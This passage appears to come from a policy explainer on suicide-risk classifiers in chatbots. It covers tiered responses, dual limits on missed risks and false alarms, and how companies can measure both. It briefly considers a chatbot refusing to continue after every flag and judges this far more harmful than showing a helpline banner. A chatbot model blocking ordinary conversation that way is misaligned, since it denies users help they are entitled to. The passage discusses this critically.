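A detector that is right once in eight flags is good enough for the first two responses, but not for the third, sending emergency services. That also requires evidence of immediate danger, which a sign of suicidal thinking doesn't provide. If a company offers this response at all, a trained person should talk to the user and decide whether to send help.

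Ash's classifier can display a banner with crisis resources while the chatbot keeps talking. A false alarm then does little harm, because someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago can see the helpline number and carry on. It would do much more harm if the chatbot refused to continue after every flag.

### Two limits instead of one

A company can meet any limit on missed risks by flagging everyone, but the example service would then raise 998,500 false alarms a week. A limit on false alarms alone is just as easy to meet, by flagging no one.

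A regulator could instead require a detector to miss no more than 5% of at-risk users and wrongly flag no more than 1% of everyone else. The limit on false alarms would need to be much stricter when a flag triggers a refusal or a call to emergency services than when it triggers a helpline banner. The company should measure both error rates on the same version and setting of the detector. Otherwise, it could report missed risks from a setting that flags many users and false alarms from one that flags few.

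False alarms are much easier to measure than missed risks, because they are all among the flagged conversations. If one flag in eight is correct, clinicians who read 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations can estimate the share of correct flags to within about 3 percentage points. A company can therefore report how many people it flags by mistake before it knows how many it misses.
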